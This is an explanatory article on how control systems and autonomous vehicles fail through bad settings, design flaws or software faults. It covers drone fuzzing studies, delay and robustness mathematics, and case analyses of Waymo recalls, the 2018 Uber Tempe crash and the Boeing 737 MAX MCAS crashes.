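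The team reported the 87 new bugs to the developers, who had confirmed eight and patched seven by the time the paper appeared. Kim and colleagues also treat the bugs as a security problem, because a malicious operator could crash a drone with a value from the official range and then claim to have followed the documentation.

The halving method assumes that once a setting becomes unstable, moving it further in the same direction will not make it stable again. Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, found an exception in ArduPilot. One parameter gives the autopilot the vertical position of its motion sensor in the drone. The halving search found −2.5 stable and skipped everything between there and the default of 0, so it missed unstable values between −1.0 and 0.

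Their own tool changes many settings at once. They first flew a simulated drone with various settings and used the logs of stable flights to train a neural network to predict the drone's next state. The tool starts with 1,000 copies of the default configuration, alters and recombines them, and keeps those for which the network predicts the largest deviation. After many rounds, it tests the worst ones in a simulator. Because the network replaces most of the test flights, the tool could find 1,000 suspect configurations of six parameters in about 26 minutes. The older method could complete only 78 flights in that time.

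With 20 parameters, the tool flagged 2,319 configurations, and the simulator confirmed 2,036 as faulty. Only two of those crashed the simulated drone. Another 968 required more thrust than the motors might be able to supply, 500 sent it off course and two left it stuck in place. The remaining 564 exposed a gap in ArduPilot's safety checks, which blocked takeoff with these settings but allowed them once the drone was in the air. Han and colleagues also tried 106 of the faulty configurations on real drones, which strayed off course or crashed. In one test, the operator switched to landing mode, but the drone could not stabilise itself enough to land.

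The tool was looking for bad configurations, so these numbers do not measure how likely an ordinary user is to choose one. They do show why it is hard to write a safe manual. Han and colleagues calculated several alternative sets of parameter ranges. A narrow set contained 28 of the tested configurations, including one faulty one, while a wide set contained 236, including 133 faulty ones. The narrow set is much safer, but it may rule out settings that a pilot needs for a fast or steeply tilted flight. The safe limit for one parameter also depends on the values of the others, which a list of separate minimums and maximums cannot express.

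Later research includes *ConTest*, which guides its tests with Lyapunov functions, mathematical measures of how far a system is from settling down. It found 253 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, of which 58 were new, and the vendors acknowledged 54. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, covers RVFuzzer and newer tools such as PHYS-FUZZ, which uses a robot's size, path and time to impact to find situations where it is likely to collide.

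### How common are bad settings?

The best-known figure for self-driving cars comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020), which attributes 136 of 499 bugs (27.25%) in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, to incorrect configuration. The bugs came from code changes that the projects had accepted by July 2019 and whose titles or tags contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "error". Two researchers independently classified each one by cause, symptom and affected component.

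However, "configuration" in this study mostly means the files that developers use to compile, build and install the software, rather than weights, gains or thresholds. In 79 of the 136 cases, the symptom was that the software would not build or install, so it could not have caused a collision. Only five of the 136 affected driving, such as speed control or stopping, compared with 70 of the 139 bugs in algorithms.

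Garcia and colleagues could also have put a bad weight in a different category. They counted 29 bugs involving wrong calculations or numerical values and 47 involving variables with wrong assignments or starting values. Some of those may have involved settings that people could change, but others were ordinary programming mistakes. The 27.25% is therefore not an estimate of how often people choose bad parameters, and the true share could be higher or lower.

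A newer and larger study has the same difficulty. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) classified 1,331 bug fixes in two driving systems and traced 887, or two-thirds, to algorithms. The three most common types of configuration fix accounted for 207, or about 16%, but those types also include changes to build files and hardware settings.

For drones, Canelas and colleagues cite a study of PX4 and ArduPilot in which 19.6% of bugs were misconfigurations. This category is closer to badly chosen settings, since it includes misused or missing parameters and limits that depend on the hardware. But it also includes inconsistencies between sensors or software libraries, so it too covers more than badly chosen values. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show that cars have worse settings than drones.

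None of these percentages measures harm. A failed installation and a drone that flies into a wall each count as one bug, and developers may fix either before anyone is in danger. In Garcia and colleagues' sample, the reports explicitly described a safety or security problem for only five of the 499 bugs. Three of those were configuration bugs, but five cases are too few to support a rate. Bug counts also leave out bad settings that nobody reports, such as a braking threshold that works on dry roads but has never been used on ice. To estimate the harm from bad settings, researchers would need to classify accidents by cause and know how far the vehicles had travelled.

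The robot study by Canelas and colleagues is more useful for identifying kinds of mistake than for counting them. They started with 67,189 questions from a help forum for ROS developers and kept those with accepted answers and relevant keywords. They excluded questions about building and installing software, because those errors usually produce a message that helps developers find them. They then read relevant questions in batches until no new kinds of mistake appeared, stopping after 228.

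The resulting list had 50 sub-categories. The team reviewed 18 techniques for detecting or preventing misconfigurations, published from 2018 to 2022, and found that 27 of the sub-categories were not covered by any of them. These included every kind of timing mistake, such as the queue that was too short for the robot's cameras.

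## How can a controller with reasonable settings still do harm?

People choose a controller's settings using a model of the system, and every model leaves something out. If it leaves out a delay, a gain that works perfectly in the model can cause ever-larger swings in the real system, as it did for the heater with the lagging thermometer.

### A delay missing from the model

Suppose a motor points a security camera. Let x be the angle between the camera and its target, and let u be the turning speed that the controller commands. The model assumes that the motor obeys at once:

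dx/dt = u

Engineers call such a system an integrator, because the angle is the running total of all the commanded movement. The controller's objective penalises error and effort, with weights q and r:

J = ∫ (q x² + r u²) dt

Let k = √(q/r), and let x₀ be the error at the start. For any commands that eventually bring the camera to its target, the cost can also be written as:

J = √(qr) x₀² + r ∫ (u + kx)² dt

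We can check this by expanding the square, which gives the original cost plus the term 2rkxu. Since u = dx/dt, that term is rk times the rate at which x² changes, so over the whole movement it adds up to −rk x₀², which cancels the √(qr) x₀² in front. No command can change the first part of the cost, and the second part is never negative. The best command is therefore u = −kx, which makes the second part zero, so the optimal controller is a single gain, k = √(q/r).

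If q/r is 1, the gain is 1, and a camera that is 10 degrees off target starts turning at 10 degrees per second. If q/r is 100, the gain is 10, and the camera starts at 100 degrees per second. In the model, neither camera can overshoot, because its speed falls to zero along with the error.

Now suppose that each command takes τ seconds to reach the motor. The camera then responds to an old error:

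dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

At the boundary between swings that die away and swings that grow, the swings keep a constant size, as in x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωτ) on the right. A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match if ωτ = π/2 and ω = k. The boundary is therefore at kτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

*Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) gives a method for finding which side of the boundary is stable. The loop is stable without a delay, and as the delay grows, it can become unstable only by passing through a point where its swings stay the same size. In this loop, longer delays never restore stability. The camera therefore settles only if the gain times the delay is below π/2, the same condition that *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016)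 gives. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) adds a lower threshold of 1/e, or about 0.37. Up to that value, a camera that starts at rest does not overshoot.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the results are:

| q/r | Gain | Gain × delay | What the camera does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Settles without overshooting |
| 25 | 5 | 1.0 | Overshoots, then settles |
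| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | Swings more and more widely |

With a gain of 10, a camera that is 10 degrees off target doesn't move for the first 0.2 seconds. It then turns at 100 degrees per second for the next 0.2 seconds, because the controller calculated those commands while the error was still 10 degrees. This takes it 10 degrees past the target, and further commands based on old positions carry it to 15 degrees past. The next swings reach about 21 and 29 degrees. The shower with the high gain has the same problem. According to *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, "any bather will get scalded if sufficiently impatient".

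### Two cures for one fault

The swings die away if q/r is lowered below about 62, which brings the gain below 7.85. They also disappear if the delay is added to the model. The controller can then predict where the camera will be when a new command takes effect, by adding to its current position the movement from commands that have not yet taken effect. Engineers call this dead-time compensation. With a gain of 10 on the predicted error, the camera starts moving after 0.2 seconds and cuts the error from 10 degrees to 1.4 in the next 0.2 seconds.

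Either change would work, so a successful repair doesn't show what was at fault. If the specification defines the command only as −kx, the swings are reference behaviour. In that case they are a parameter failure if the manual allows a q/r of 1, and a design failure if the lowest q/r it allows is 70. If the specification requires a prediction and the programmer left it out, any harm is a controller failure, even though a lower q/r would also have prevented it.

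Some systems with delays cannot be stabilised by any fixed gain. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) considers a system whose error grows by itself at a rate ρ. If the delay is 1/ρ or longer, no fixed gain can stabilise it. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, for example, no fixed gain works if the error doubles every 0.14 seconds or faster. If the gain is the only setting, the resulting harm is a design failure.

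### Stability margins

Engineers can't list everything a model leaves out, so they calculate how much model error the control loop can tolerate. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the real system's response can differ from the model's before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees in a full cycle. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) gives 30 degrees as the usual minimum.

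According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a delay leaves the size of each swing unchanged but adds a lag proportional to the swing's frequency. Without the delay, the camera has a phase margin of 90 degrees, or a quarter of a swing, at any gain. But a higher gain makes the critical swing faster. A quarter of that swing lasts 1.57 seconds with a gain of 1 and 0.157 seconds with a gain of 10. The 0.2-second delay is therefore within the margin at a gain of 1 but exceeds it at a gain of 10.

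The camera's controller is a *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, which minimises squared costs for a linear model. According to the textbook page *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, such a controller has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees for any linear system and any weights that meet the standard conditions. The loop also stays stable if the actuator, the part that carries out the commands, is anywhere from half as strong as the model assumes to many times stronger. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR design with a method called backstepping for controlling an aircraft that rocks from side to side. The two designs had equally large margins in the case tested, but only the LQR margins are guaranteed at every speed and altitude that a production design has to cover.

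Settings from a respected source can also have poor stability margins. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) describes the Ziegler–Nichols rules, which engineers have used since the 1940s to choose PID gains after a short experiment. The rules were very successful, but the loops they produce lack robustness. In an example with an atomic force microscope, the rules give a proportional gain of 8.67. A newer rule gives 3.47 and roughly doubles the stability margin, from 0.31 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the edge of instability.

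### Doyle's three-word abstract

The LQR guarantee assumes that the controller can measure the system's whole state, such as every position and speed, which is rarely possible. *Linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control therefore adds a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the state from noisy measurements and the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers, unlike LQR controllers, have no guaranteed margins.

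Doyle proved this with a small unstable system that has two state variables, only one of which the controller can measure. The designer chooses q, the weight on error, and σ, the assumed strength of the random disturbances. The real actuator is m times as strong as the one in the model. The loop is unstable if:

m > 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, so an actuator just over 1% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. If q and σ are both 9,600, the limit is 0.01%. In both cases the controller is optimal for the model. Raising q or σ makes the design in this example more fragile, although engineers had often raised them hoping to make a design less sensitive to errors in the model.

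If the actuator is 3% too strong, a design with q and σ at 60 becomes unstable, but one with both at 1 stays stable. Any resulting harm is therefore a parameter failure if the manual permits the lower values. If the actuator is 10% too strong, the harm is a design failure, because no values of q and σ let the controller tolerate an excess above 6.25%.

Doyle's example is extreme, though he noted that stable systems can have tiny margins too. But his result rules out only a guarantee that covers all LQG controllers. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows how to calculate how much model error a particular design can tolerate. Doyle himself advised testing the margins of each design.

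### Robust control

Doyle also suggested a repair by designing the Kalman filter as if the system had extra noise. This makes the estimates somewhat less accurate but can recover much of LQR's margin, and it became part of a method called loop transfer recovery. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) lists several other methods engineers developed in response. *H∞ control* limits the worst response at any frequency, whereas LQG minimises an average. *μ analysis* calculates how large certain errors in the model can become before the loop may go unstable. *DK synthesis* alternates between that calculation and improving the controller. These methods belong to *robust control*, in which the designer states how far the real system may differ from the model and looks for a controller that works throughout that range.

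Each detector at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, has more than 300 controllers, which hold its mirrors and other parts in position but also add noise to its measurements. MacMillan and McCuller calculated LQG controllers for one of the mirror-alignment loops. These reduced noise very well in the model, but their phase margins were all below 10 degrees, so a small drift in the equipment could have made them unstable.

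They then put a limit, γ, on how much the loop can amplify at any frequency. The phase margin in radians is at least about 1/γ, so a limit of 1.27 gives 0.79 radians, or 45 degrees. Compared with LIGO's hand-tuned controller at the same phase margin, the new designs could cut the loss of detection range from this noise by a factor of about ten, and mirror motion by a factor of about four. A larger margin still meant more noise, so the designer also has to choose γ, and setting it too high can bring back the original problem.

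### When the actuator reaches its limit

An actuator *saturates* when it reaches its limit, such as when a throttle is fully open. If the controller has an integral term, which adds up past errors, saturation can cause *integrator windup*. Åström and Murray simulate windup in a car with its cruise control set to 20 metres per second.

The car reaches a 6-degree hill and slows down, so the controller opens the throttle fully. The throttle can't open any further, but the car is still too slow, so the integral term keeps growing. With an integral gain of 0.1, an average error of 1 metre per second for 20 seconds adds 2 to the command, and full throttle is only 1. After about 20 seconds on the hill, the car is back at 20 metres per second, but the command is still far above full throttle, so the car keeps accelerating. The integral term starts to shrink only once the car is too fast, and the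 speed takes about 15 more seconds to settle.

The usual remedy, called anti-windup, measures the difference between the commanded throttle and the throttle the engine can deliver, and uses it to pull the integral term back. In the simulation, this removes the large overshoot, but it doesn't make the engine stronger, and the University of Illinois' *Lecture 10B* notes that the slower response remains. A Kalman filter needs a similar correction, because its estimates become inaccurate if it receives the command instead of what the actuator did.

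### When the solver has no answer

An optimiser takes time to search for the best plan at every step. If the search takes 0.2 seconds, it creates the same delay as the camera's slow command. Lengthening the prediction horizon to improve the plans may also lengthen the search, and so make the loop unstable.

Sometimes no plan satisfies all of the controller's limits. Suppose a car must always stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle in front, and another driver cuts in 8 metres ahead. Braking cannot restore the missing 2 metres instantly, so every plan breaks the limit. The car then follows its fallback rule. If that rule is to repeat the last command, and the last command was to accelerate, the car accelerates towards the other vehicle. Designers can prevent this by replacing the strict limit with a heavy penalty for breaking it, or by making the fallback a controlled stop.

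A solver can also return a bad answer without running out of time. In the LIGO work, very high weights on detection range caused numerical errors, and the solver either failed or returned a controller that was not optimal. Lowering the weight avoids the problem, but if the solver is specified to return the optimal controller for every permitted weight, harm from a bad answer still counts as a controller failure.

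### False readings, mode changes and software faults

A controller corrects the error its sensors measure. If the camera's angle sensor reads 10 degrees too high, the controller will hold the camera 10 degrees off target while the measured error is zero. Better tuning would only bring the camera to the wrong angle faster. A false reading can do far more damage in an aircraft, as it did in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Designers can add a second sensor and set a limit on how far the two readings may differ.

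Many controllers also switch between modes, such as manual and automatic. Suppose an operator holds a valve at 30% by hand for ten minutes while the temperature stays 2 degrees below its target. If the integral term keeps running with a gain of 0.01, it grows by 0.01 × 2 × 600 = 12, and the valve jumps by an extra 12 percentage points when the operator switches back to automatic. Åström and Murray solve this by making the automatic command follow the manual one until the switch.

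A controller can also do harm by switching between two modes that are each safe on their own. For example, a system might have two errors, x and y. In each cycle, mode A changes (x, y) to (0, 2x), while mode B changes it to (2y, 0). Either mode removes both errors within two cycles if it stays on. But if the controller starts at (1, 0) in mode A and changes mode every cycle, the errors become (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and then (16, 0). Keeping the controller in each mode for at least two cycles would prevent this growth.

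Plain software faults include reversed signs, overwritten values and missed special cases. Suppose the camera is at 359 degrees and its target is at 1 degree. The shortest route is 2 degrees forwards, but a program that simply subtracts one angle from the other will turn the camera 358 degrees backwards. If the specification requires the shortest route, the programmer has made a mistake and any harm results from a controller failure. The program is correct if the specification defines the control error as the plain difference between the two angles, and the mistake is then in the design.

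The table sorts these causes by the earlier definitions.

| Cause | Parameter failure | Design failure | Controller failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windup | The integral or anti-windup gain was wrong | The design has no anti-windup | The program omits the specified anti-windup |
| Slow solver | The horizon was too long | The specified search is always too slow | The solver misses a deadline that the specification guarantees |
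| No permitted plan | A limit was too strict | The specified fallback is dangerous | The program runs the wrong fallback |
| False reading | The threshold for disagreement was too high | The design has no check on the sensor | The program skips a specified check |
| Mode change | The minimum time in each mode was too short | The design has no minimum time | The program switches when it should not |
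| Coding mistake | None, if the mistake alone caused the harm | None, because the specification was right | The program departs from the specification |

### When the valve is to blame

Broken equipment outside the controller makes it harder to classify the cause of harm. A specialist writing for instrumentation.co.za describes a small vessel at an industrial plant whose liquid level was always swinging and often reached the limits that trigger a shutdown. Staff had retuned the controller many times without success. The specialist put it in manual and commanded the valve to open in steps of 5%, watching an old flowmeter that was badly out of calibration but could still show whether the flow changed. The flow didn't change until the command had moved by 15%, which meant that the valve was sticking or its linkage was loose.

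Reference behaviour depends on the actual situation, which here includes the bad valve. If no permitted tuning could have worked with the valve, harm from the swings would count as a design failure, although most engineers would blame the valve.

A setting can compensate for broken equipment, as the very high gain did on the distillation column. In another case from instrumentation.co.za, a plant's valve kept sticking in molasses until someone tuned the loop to be slightly unstable. If the plant had kept its normal tuning and the stuck valve had caused a spill, the spill would have been a parameter failure by definition, even though the settings suited a working valve.

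## Which was it in vehicle accidents?

To classify an accident, an investigator has to know what the controller was designed to do, which settings it was using and what it did. Few public records include all of this. The seven cases here come from short recall filings that the robotaxi company Waymo wrote about its own cars and from long reports by official accident investigators.

People chose priorities, limits or thresholds for all of these machines, so the same definitions apply even though none is strictly a simple optimiser. The cars use learned software to recognise objects, and the two aircraft systems follow fixed rules without comparing options.

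| Case | What happened | Likeliest verdict | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | A car hit a pole that its software had given a low damage score | Parameter or design failure | Weak |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | Cars drove away from stopped buses to avoid being in the way | Parameter or design failure | Fairly strong for the recalled behaviour, weak for later incidents |
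| Waymo, flood (2026) | A car detected flood water, slowed and drove in | Parameter or design failure | Weak |
| Waymo, construction zones (2026) | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Undecided | Weak |
| Uber, Tempe (2018) | A test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road | Design failure, made worse by settings | Strong |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | Software repeatedly pushed two airliners' noses down | Design failure, made worse by a setting | Strong |
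| Qantas Flight 72 (2008) | An airliner pitched down twice after false sensor data | Faulty equipment combined with a design failure | Strong |

"Parameter or design failure" means that the controller probably behaved as designed and configured, but the public record does not show whether a different setting could have prevented the harm.

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, such a crash needed four conditions at once. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge mapped between it and the driving surface. The perception software had to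 give it a low damage score. The pole had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

In the invented crash described earlier, the engineers could look up the post's score in a table and see that it was too low. Waymo has not published how its software arrived at the real pole's score, and the space for the cause on the form contains only "NR", for "not reported". If engineers had entered a low value for poles, the crash was a parameter failure. If the software should have calculated a high score but miscalculated it, the crash was a controller failure. If the calculation method was unsuitable for poles and no setting would have corrected it, the crash was a design failure.

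Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard road edges to the map to meet the company's specifications. That wording suggests that the old map may not have met them, in which case the car was also working from faulty data. Either repair might have prevented the crash by removing one of the four conditions, so the repairs don't show which part was to blame.

The recall covered 672 cars and software dating back to March 2022, so the low score could have been in use for more than two years before a crash in which the other three conditions were also present.

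### An old priority and a new prediction

The school-bus recall is the clearest example of a setting that became harmful because something else changed. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), again written by Waymo, explains why. Features in the cars had long kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

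Waymo did not publish the numbers, but invented ones can illustrate this. Suppose the penalty for waiting is 20 times the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 10. The old software estimates the probability at 10%, so the penalty for waiting is 2 and the car waits. The new software estimates it at 60%, so the penalty for waiting is 12 and the car passes the bus. Nobody has changed the 20 or the 10. The 20 was always too high whenever the estimate exceeded 50%, but no test with the old predictions would have revealed that.

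Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed the stop arm. Engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

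Waymo changed the priority, although the harm began with the predictions. If the new prediction software worked as specified, the cars were showing reference behaviour, and the violations were a parameter failure if the priority was a setting or a design failure if it was not. If the specification required accurate predictions around school buses, the violations were a controller failure, because accurate predictions would have kept the cars waiting. Waymo's explanation favours the first reading, since Waymo described the priority as inappropriate and did not call the predictions faulty.

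### School buses after the fix

By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, including some after the fix, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine came before the August software release, the new predictions can't have caused them.

The immediate cause of one later incident was instead a remote worker's wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other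 vehicles also passed the bus, all with human drivers as far as the report indicates.

The worker's answer had the same effect as a false sensor reading. If the design required the car to accept the answer, its next move was reference behaviour. Changing the priority in November could not have prevented that move, because the car no longer classified the situation as one that required waiting. Waymo could have prevented it by requiring a second opinion when the car's cameras detected a stop arm, or perhaps by giving the worker better information.

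The NTSB opened its inquiry on 23 January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean it ends in early 2027. The preliminary report gives no probable cause, and the inquiry was still open in November 2026.

NHTSA is separately investigating whether the recall worked, in a query it opened on 6 November 2026 that covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

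The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. Suppose the cars committed 20 violations in those two months and 40 in the next ten. Two-thirds of the violations would have followed the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 4. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential. A fair comparison would also need to account for how often the cars encountered stopped buses.

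### Slowing down for flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

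The detection worked, so the problem lay in what the car did next. The planner may have weighed the danger of the water against that of stopping in fast traffic, in which case the failure was in its parameters. For instance, with penalties of 5 for stopping and 50 for entering deep water, the car would drive on whenever it estimated the chance of deep water at less than 10%. Alternatively, the design may have offered no response except slowing down, or it may have called for a stop that the program failed to carry out.

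NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the cause blank. Waymo says the defect is limited to "higher speed roadways", which suggests the software handled water differently on fast roads. Such a difference is more likely to come from a rule or a setting than from a random fault, but this is an inference from one phrase.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its 3,791 cars away from places and weather in which they might meet a flooded fast road. This would reduce the danger whatever the cause, so it provides no further evidence of what the cause was. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

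The filing also leaves out an earlier incident. WPXI reported that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, more than two weeks before the first event in Waymo's chronology. If both cars did the same thing, a random fault is even less likely.

### Closed lanes and two explanations

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. Waymo said the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

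These explanations lead to different verdicts. If a car recognises a closed lane and enters it anyway to avoid a hazard in its own lane, it may be following a bad priority, as in the school-bus case. If it doesn't recognise the closure, better priorities won't help, and the classification depends on what the specification required of the perception software. The miss could be a controller failure or one of the technical limitations that ISO 21448 covers.

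The filing describes 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The "and/or" applies to these seven, and the filing does not divide them between the two explanations. Either explanation could account for what a passenger described after a Waymo entered a San Francisco construction zone that month. The passenger recalled signs and lights, and said that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, CBS News).

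In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described a remedy that would help its cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. The version of 2 July adds that the new software would "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". The software also improved recognition and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Because all 3,871 cars received these changes together, nobody can tell from the results which change mattered.

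The changes were not enough. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a new recall for which it had no software remedy yet (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The priorities may still have been wrong, recognition may still have been poor, or there may have been a third problem, but the new incidents show that Waymo had not fully identified or corrected the causes by June.

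### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB had access to the car's data and published a detailed report in 2019. It includes this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
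| 5.2 | Classified her as "other" and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |
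| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it tracked her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was walking into the car's lane.

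Uber's engineers included the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the car time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The engineers also limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, but not to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

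These rules and numbers affected one another. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Even braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) = 27 metres to stop. So if the engineers had set the delay to zero and changed nothing else, the car would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision. The only difference would have been that it sounded its alarm and began slowing gently one second earlier.

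If the design had also allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph with the original limit on how fast braking could build up. With a limit four times as high, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with less than half the energy. Raising the limit could therefore have made a large difference, but only if Uber had first changed the rule to allow that braking.

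After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20, allowed braking to reduce an impact, and had the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. It then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. In this replay, the software identified Herzberg about 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have been early enough to stop.

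The crash was mainly a design failure. The car behaved as designed, which rules out a controller failure, but its software tracked Herzberg so badly that no braking setting would have prevented the collision. The braking limits and the delay made the impact worse than it had to be. The evidence for this is strong, although Uber ran the replay itself and changed many things at once.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the operator, who had been looking at a phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors. This doesn't contradict the classification, because the operator was the backup for a controller designed to hand over emergencies. The controller gave its alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for even an attentive person to use it.

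### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) rose above a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

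Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect at low speeds, so in 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, because slow flight doesn't produce high g-forces. After that, a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

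On 29 October 2018, one of the two sensors on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it with the trim switches on the control column. Using the switches also reset MCAS, so it could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The nose-down movements added up, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The following March, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

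MCAS did what its specification required on both flights, repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. The software had no way to detect the error, even though the aircraft carried a second sensor that gave a very different angle.

One reason to call the crashes a parameter failure is that Boeing had raised a limit to about four times its earlier value. A lower limit would have given the pilots more time. But the old limit of 0.6 degrees was too small to solve the low-speed handling problem, so it was arguably not a permitted setting for the aircraft as designed. The limit also applied to each activation and not to the total, so repeated activation weakened it. Five uncorrected movements of 0.6 degrees add up to 3 degrees, more than one movement of 2.5 degrees.

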